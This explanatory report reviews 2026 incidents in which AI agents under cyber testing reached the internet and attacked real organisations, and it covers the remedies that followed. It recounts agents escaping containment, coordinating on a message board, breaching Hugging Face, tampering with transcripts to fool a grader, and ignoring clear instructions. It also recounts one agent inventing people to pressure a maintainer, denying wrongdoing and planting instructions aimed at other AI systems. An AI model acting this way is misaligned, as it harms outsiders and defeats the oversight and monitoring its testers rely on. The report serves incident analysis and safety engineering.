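| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin exchanging messages on the shared service. |
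| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a run of ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared service. OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
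| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
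| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

In its July statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This gives the company more credit than its later report supports. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and in the report OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the attack on its own systems. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the event.

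Hugging Face's response was only part of the reason the attack ended. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but they don't know which one. The remaining agents were still downloading private code early on 13 July, and Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

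### The scale of the attack and the harm it did

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the agents on the board at the time took part. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

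The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The reports don't give the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched or how long each could run, so these shares alone can't be used to compare how likely the two models were to misbehave.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took passwords, keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public areas of the site. They changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. They went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

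Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. The agents used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack. They stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another, unnamed company. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

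Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone obtained the weights of either model. What escaped from the test was the models' own actions.

### What the agents were trying to do

Evidence about the agents' goals comes mainly from their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI first said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

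Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this grader worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

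Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's August summary, acknowledges that most agents already had their flags but still names looking up solutions as a primary driver.

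Unsolvable tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one they had solved. Agents stuck on a hard task also tended to run longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

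These figures also cast doubt on the test's scores. Even the lower estimate implies about 270 impossible tasks, yet only 198 had gone unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's models had passed dozens of tasks without solving them as intended, which a grader that checks only the flag would not detect.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to.

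Many agents also made sacrifices to help the others, and some risked failing their own task or crashing their own run to find out something useful to the group. This doesn't fit with each agent simply maximising its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, and thinks they carried this habit into situations where they were supposed to work alone.

The agents also tried to conceal what they were doing. At least 20% of the agents in the reviewers' dataset showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of their transcripts, mostly as experiments. Their stated aim was to deceive the automated grader. The reviewers found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people.

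### What the outside reviewers could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and did not yet know that agents had falsified some records. They eventually had good data on the main events. Of 100 messages they picked at random, 99 came from agents whose transcripts they had.

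OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere at OpenAI, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess the safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. They could not run the internal model themselves, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

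OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. It withheld details such as the exact number of agents and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so the reviewers paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also say they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers.

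The review's most serious limitation was its reliance on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their account of the main events is probably sound, because several kinds of record support it, but their percentages for motives and intentions are much less certain.

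Readers outside OpenAI have less information. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompt clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw. CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI* says that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

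### Three assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that its network boundary would hold. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that had it. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, and it repaired the weakness it found in early July. Agents then reached the internet again, by a different route, about three hours after the start of the earliest run in the reviewers' data.

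This assumption is especially hard to rely on in a cyber test, because the tester builds the boundary from software and then asks the model to find flaws in software. If the model is better at this than the tester expected, the tester may find out from an escape instead of a score. A biology test of written questions does not have this problem.

OpenAI had also assumed that separate runs could not affect one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out and a developer launches 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one gets out is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. The developer should expect about two escapes if the runs are separate, but if the agents can exchange messages, the first one out can tell all the others how it escaped. Much the same thing happened at OpenAI, where the message board also kept an agent's discoveries after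 its run had ended, so later agents could start from them.

The third assumption was that monitoring would catch trouble in time. The agents had internet access for about three days before they got the first confirmed secrets out of Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI had time to intervene. It had built systems that scan models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well it would catch a different kind of failure.

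OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board, but staff let the run continue. The leaders handling the July outage still did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes this problem in its title. That is a fair reading of those weeks, because OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests before the attack began, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked.

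### A security failure and an alignment failure

Those who see a security failure argue that testers should never rely on the model they are testing to behave well. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers it a mistake to build controls around predictions of what a model will do. Nobody can list everything a model might try, but controls outside the model can limit what it can do. On this view, the agents' motives hardly matter, because a stronger boundary would have contained them whether they wanted solutions, information about the scorer or something else.

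One argument that this was an alignment failure is that the agents had clear instructions and often recognised that they were breaking them. A security flaw explains how they reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them kept going. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and in some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. This resembles the earlier experiments in which models that learned to cheat on code also misbehaved elsewhere. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed, and the outside reviewers did not study whether they did.

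CyberScoop summarises OpenAI as concluding that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This is right about the causes, because the break-in required both failures. If the boundary had held, the agents would still have tried to cheat, but they would not have harmed anyone outside. The weaknesses in the boundary would also have done no damage that day if the agents had stopped when they found that a task was impossible.

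OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, is less convincing. The exact sequence may have been unusual, but broken tasks are common in large training runs, as OpenAI acknowledges in its report. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent, and agents had been improvising message boards since May.

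Testers can fix the containment failure more easily than the alignment failure. Before a test begins, they can inspect a network, cut its connections and try to break through it. They have no comparable way to confirm that a new model will respect its limits, and finding out what a model will do is often the purpose of the test. Developers should work on both, but they can't rely on alignment they haven't yet measured.

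### Safeguards against users also restrain the model

A classifier that blocks hacking does so whether a user or the model itself chose the target. Developers usually explain refusals and classifiers as protection against people who would misuse a model, and on that view removing them for a capability test seems safe because the only users are the testers. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to judge whether the missing classifiers would have prevented the attack, but they think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

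The other missing protections may have mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. In experiments it describes as preliminary, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That would not have been enough without better isolation, because a hundredfold reduction would still leave roughly seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent with a message board had been able to start the attack.

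Testers still need to remove refusals and classifiers to find out what a model can do. The test environment then has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would have blocked. It has to be strong enough to contain a model that tries to escape, even if nobody has trained the model to be malicious. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its containment and paused some of its training.

Testers also don't have to remove every safeguard to get an accurate score. A classifier that blocks all hacking would ruin a hacking test, but testers can block attacks on everything except the assigned target without ruining it. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person doesn't make the agents any worse at the task either. OpenAI could have left its monitors running in July and still measured everything it wanted to measure.

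## Two test environments connected to the internet, one by mistake and one on purpose

OpenAI's agents had to get through a weak point in their test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. In two other cases from 2026, models attacked outsiders without having to break out, because their test environments were already connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had left its connection open by mistake, while the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had provided one on purpose.

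### Break-ins that nobody noticed

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into real computer systems. These runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, and all three happened in tests that Irregular had built.

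In these capture-the-flag exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers to find the flag. Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, but the models still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

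Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. Its fictional target had the same name as a real website, and when it had trouble reaching the simulated company, it broke into the real one. It took passwords and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real machines installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

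Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic and Irregular had also missed the incidents, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

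### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million. Counting the six runs instead doubles the rate to about 43 per million. Neither figure is a good estimate of how likely a model is to attack a real target.

The six runs were not independent, since four of them resulted from the same coincidence of names. The count also includes only the cases Anthropic found, and its first search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. In a second report, published in September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

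Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude read those and found no serious incidents beyond the same four. This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but it is still unclear how many runs to divide the incidents by, because in most of them the model may never have had both an open connection and a reason to use it. A tester needs to know how often a model attacks outsiders when it is online and cannot reach its assigned target. Anthropic doesn't give that figure, but it is probably much higher than 43 per million.

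### Other companies' models at Irregular

OpenAI and Meta soon reported cases of their own. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that exploited a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake, so both models may have attacked the same site. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test and given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three companies compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

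CyberScoop reports that Irregular acknowledged making internet access available unintentionally. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular attributed every incident disclosed since Anthropic's to the same fault. The company traced the fault to a single evaluation scenario and said it had fixed the problem before 30 July. It also told Semafor that no model had broken out of its isolated environment (a "sandbox escape"), which agrees with the developers' accounts.

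Irregular's claim about a single scenario is harder to accept, because Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario". Irregular also made its statement before Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which Anthropic also blames on a misconfiguration in a test Irregular built. If the cause was the same, the fault lasted about half a year.

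Google disclosed a case in September, also after Irregular's statement, so the statement cannot show whether Google's case had the same cause. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have reported unwanted behaviour by their agents.

### Did the models think it was a simulation?

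In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. In September, the company took back much of this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

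The revision is based mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same pieces of information, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

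Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the PyPI upload, with and without added signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays in both cases. A direct statement that a server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

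A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made the model stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule in the opening prompt might therefore have had little effect after many hours of work, but it might have kept the model from choosing such a plan at the start.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped attacking on its own, which Anthropic presented in July as a possible sign that newer models behave better. But it kept attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

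Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It could not find a single cause in the models' training, but it suspects that tasks open to cheating contributed. During an overhaul in the spring, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. To test its suspicion, it trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the model it started from and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much.

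That fits the earlier evidence that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it does not show what happened to Mythos 5. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined. The open internet connection is a more certain cause, and Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### The British test with the internet left on

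From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two imitation networks, or cyber ranges, to compare a new range with an existing one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes these choices as common practice in tests of leading models.

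In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, many of them connected.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and pressured a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide what goes into the project, to approve it, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and submitted a different version. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden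 instructions meant for other AI systems. Another agent publicly posted messages and account details for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

That means the runs were not independent, as at OpenAI, so the 8% of runs with unsanctioned action doesn't reliably show how often a single agent working alone would take such action. But it is roughly 1,900 times the share of runs in Anthropic's review. Mythos 5 took part in both cases, and most of the gap probably reflects the circumstances rather than a difference between the models, because every AISI agent was online and had a hard task.

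AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI was relying on general security monitoring, which looks for odd traffic, and had nothing designed to watch what the agents were doing during the test. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

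No agent tried to break out into AISI's other systems, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. It acknowledges that this was sometimes a narrow escape, because human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped the worst attempts. It is hard to believe that AISI's case was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' tools were, a possibility some commentators raised about the incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

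### Why it happened, and what AISI changed

AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended limits. OpenAI's unsolvable tasks had a similar effect. Such obstacles cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

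AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post reporting that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but both involve a model looking for a way around the task it was given.

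AISI responded by building into its cyber ranges the kind of detailed network controls it already used in all its other tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also began introducing monitoring that can block an agent's action as it happens, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

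### When the model learns that its target is a person

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. AISI gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would cause harm and then carried it out.

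The model's mistakes about its surroundings also ran in one direction. It justified attacks by wrongly treating real targets as simulated, but AISI found no cases where it mistook a simulated target for a real one. A model that was merely confused would sometimes have made the second mistake too. The pattern fits what AISI calls motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it continue.

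When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time. The three other models Anthropic tried did so 0 to 13% of the time (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack therefore depended heavily on the model as well as on the open connection. Such replays may be harder or easier on other models, though, because those models must continue a plan that Mythos 5 devised.

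AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that a flat statement that the internet was real could stop the PyPI upload. But the information came in different forms, and AISI's summary described work already under way, whereas Anthropic intervened before the model committed to its plan. Both results could be right if an agent becomes harder to stop the further it gets into a task. Either way, a tester should not count on the model to stop when it learns that its target is real.

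### What open internet access adds to a test

A serious argument for leaving the internet on is that real attackers use it to find tools, read about software flaws and contact people. A model tested without it may look weaker than it is, which could lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk of internet access.

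Open internet access has limited benefit, at least for capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, because the target is part of the test environment and the model doesn't need the internet to reach it. Testers can install common tools in advance, keep local copies of software libraries, or allow connections only to approved sites. Open access can also make a score less accurate, because a model may find a published solution, as OpenAI's researchers feared when they tested gpt-oss. AISI's incident report gives no figure for how much open access changed the models' scores, so it is hard to say how much the added realism helped.

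Open internet access shows how a model treats outsiders when it gets the chance, but in September AISI measured this in simulations, without involving real outsiders. It tested whether models would attempt unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attempted these attacks more often than the company's previous models.

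The simulations thus revealed a difference between models without putting the public at risk. The July incident was a poor way to measure such differences because GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in only one of its 35 runs there, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. Testers can also run a simulation before a model has harmed anyone. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of Astra also found gaps in monitoring.

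But a simulated attack is harder to interpret than a real one. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model that attacks a simulated stranger may be reckless, or it may have correctly worked out that nobody will get hurt. Conversely, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may seem safer than it is.

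Better simulations would reduce the problem, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Comparing two models' rates in the same simulation is safer than treating either rate as a forecast, because both models face the same clues, although one may be better at spotting them.

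Testers also have to think of a situation before they can simulate it. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tried an exercise that had no intended solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its later simulations drew on what had gone wrong on the real internet. Every accident is therefore worth studying closely, but that doesn't justify keeping the connection open, because the people whose systems the agents attacked had not agreed to take part.

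### Pausing the tests and rewriting the rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and first saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. It paused its own tests only briefly. Outside partners' tests of unreleased models stayed on hold until Anthropic had written new rules for them, and by 31 August it had allowed those tests to resume.

A cyber test must now run offline by default, connected only to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before the test, the tester should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted limits should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end any run that exceeds those limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out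 whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that exceed the limits.

The rules also change the wording of prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The old wording made a claim about the environment, and when that claim turned out to be false, the model had a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

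Monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents and found that they reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. A rule that blocks any unapproved connection doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

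### What testing contracts leave out

A developer that hires an outside tester relies on equipment it doesn't control. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that testing contracts define the targets, the permitted methods and the handling of data, but rest on the assumption that the test environment works as both sides think it does. If the tester discovers months later that it misconfigured the environment, the customer may be unable to find out whether its own tests were affected.

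The column proposes that the tester keep a dated record of each run, covering the version of the environment, its actual network access, the targets, the model and which safeguards were on. The tester should have to tell every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. Customers should also have the right to ask which of their past runs used that configuration.

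Anthropic's experience supports the proposal. The company had the transcripts and the staff to search them, but it still overlooked the runs that contained the January incident. With a reliable record of which runs had been online, it could simply have looked them up. A smaller customer, with fewer transcripts and no team to read them, would depend even more on what the tester had recorded.

Such terms would still do little for the organisations that the models broke into, because those organisations are not parties to the contract. They learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, which had started looking only because of what had happened at OpenAI. A contract could require the tester and the developer to notify affected outsiders within a fixed time, and could specify who pays for the damage.

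## How test environments were rebuilt after July 2026

Preventing an accident depends on how the tester builds the test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company rebuilt the systems in which it trains and tests its most advanced models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, gives general advice to anyone who runs such tests.

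### Which tests the Australian guidance covers

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate issued a public notice about the test. OpenAI's agents also reportedly broke into an Australian government website, according to the Lowyat.NET article *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

The November guidance is for organisations that measure a model's hacking ability, such as OpenAI, and for those that test an AI agent before using it in their own cyber defence, such as a bank trying out a security product. It focuses on tests in which the model can run code or has tools, passwords or network access, and on tests in which testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards to see its full ability. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use, which the Directorate covered in earlier guidance written with agencies from the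 United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

The Directorate wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, along with security and technical staff. That is sensible, because somebody has to decide how much risk to accept and review that decision as models improve. AISI admitted that it had left that review too late.

The Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards inside the model, and the incidents of 2026 support this advice. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke clear instructions, and in Anthropic's replays a reminder to stay within the task soon lost much of its effect. A blocked network connection stays blocked regardless of the model's judgement, but prompts and safety training both depend on that judgement, which is often what the testers are trying to assess.

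OpenAI's later experiments suggested that standing instructions and other product safeguards can make attacks much rarer. Testers should use these safeguards, but the environment has to be safe without them. Similarly, the cybersecurity agencies' earlier joint guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

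### What each control prevents

The Directorate recommends threat modelling, or working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. A tester who lists everything that each part of the environment can reach should notice a route like the one OpenAI's agents took in July, through an internal service for installing software packages. But the list can't include undiscovered software flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several. Threat modelling is therefore most useful for deciding what to leave out of the environment.

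The first safeguard is to keep tests offline by default, which would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. However, an "offline" environment usually keeps a few connections, for example to record results or check who is logging in, and each is a possible way out. Going offline also does not protect the tester's own systems, such as the research cluster that agents took over inside OpenAI on 19 July.

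Tight permissions limit the damage an agent can do if it gets somewhere it shouldn't. According to the joint guidance, lapses in permissions can turn the impact of a faulty agent "from minor to catastrophic". The Directorate also recommends using passwords and digital keys that soon expire and that operators can quickly revoke, so that an agent that steals one has little time to use it.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added related controls to its general security manual. One recommends giving each application its own credentials and never sharing them between testing and production, the systems that serve real users. Credentials stolen from a test would then not work anywhere else. This doesn't stop an agent that finds a flaw that lets it in without credentials, or that uses someone else's. During the July attack, an agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials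 that their owners had accidentally left exposed on the internet, which no rule about OpenAI's own credentials could have prevented.

Keeping runs apart stops agents from pooling what they find, and the other barriers are much less effective without this separation. Suppose an agent must get through three barriers to escape and has a 1 in 100 chance at each. An agent working alone has a 1 in a million chance of getting through all three, so if a developer launches 20,000 agents, the chance that any of them escapes is about 2%. But about 200 of them will get past the first barrier, and if agents can leave one another notes, those 200 can tell the rest how. All 20,000 can then try the second barrier, and later the third, so an escape is almost certain.

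Keeping agents separate is hard, though, because they can pass messages through almost anything they share. OpenAI's agents used the software package service. Separation also doesn't stop an agent that can get out on its own.

Live monitoring can limit the harm from a failed barrier if somebody acts on the alert in time. A monitor may examine a model's reasoning, its commands and its network traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning. A model that sincerely misjudges its situation can also mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident.

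The Directorate also asks testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures, so that operators know they can isolate systems or stop a test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice about AI agents in general. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software company Checkmarx adds that someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". A rehearsal can show whether the shutdown procedure works and whether the person on duty has the authority to use it.

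A fast shutdown is of limited use if detection is slow. AISI contained its agents about an hour after detecting them, as OpenAI confirms in its own account, but by then they had been taking unsanctioned actions for three days. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its actions or remove any files, messages or malicious programs it has left on other people's computers.

Records help investigators work out what happened and whom to warn, though they don't prevent anything while a test is running. They have to be kept where the agent can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The British centre also advises operators to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent they are dealing with, which was help Hugging Face didn't have in July.

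### OpenAI's repairs in August

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

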